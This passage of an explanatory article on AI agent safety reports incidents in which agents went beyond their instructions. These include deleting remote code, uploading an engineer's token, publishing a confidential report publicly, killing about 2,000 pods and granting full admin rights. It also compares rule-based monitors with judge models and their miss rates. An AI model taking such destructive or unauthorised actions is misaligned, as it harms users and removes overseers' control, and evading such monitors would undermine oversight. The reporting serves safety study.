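Stronger models also do harm that no attacker asked for. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote copies of code after misreading an instruction and another that uploaded an engineer's access token. In August, the company reported on real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting production data. With auto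 mode, the share was 2.4%. The rates across all sessions are presumably much lower, since these figures cover only flagged ones. The people who chose auto mode may also have had different tasks.

Labels would prevent some of this harm and not the rest. Three actions that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic illustrate the difference:

| What Claude tried to do | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|
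| Publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed | A confidentiality label on the report |
| Kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs that run together on a cluster) and delete training jobs in progress | A rule that requires approval before mass deletion |
| Grant full administrative control when the user had asked for read-only billing access | A rule on which roles the agent may grant |

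If the user's own request led to the mass deletion, the context was trusted and the call sent no data to anyone, so both basic label policies would have allowed it. The same applies to the administrative role. A monitor would have stopped either action only if someone had already written a rule that covered it.

Auto mode stopped all three without such rules, because a judge model can assess situations that nobody has described. But in Anthropic's tests in March, the judge let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A company can use a monitor for the rules it can state and a judge for the rest.

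Better models lose less performance when a monitor restricts them. Without any approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 42.5% of AgentDojo's tasks with GPT-4o and 72.7% with GPT-5.
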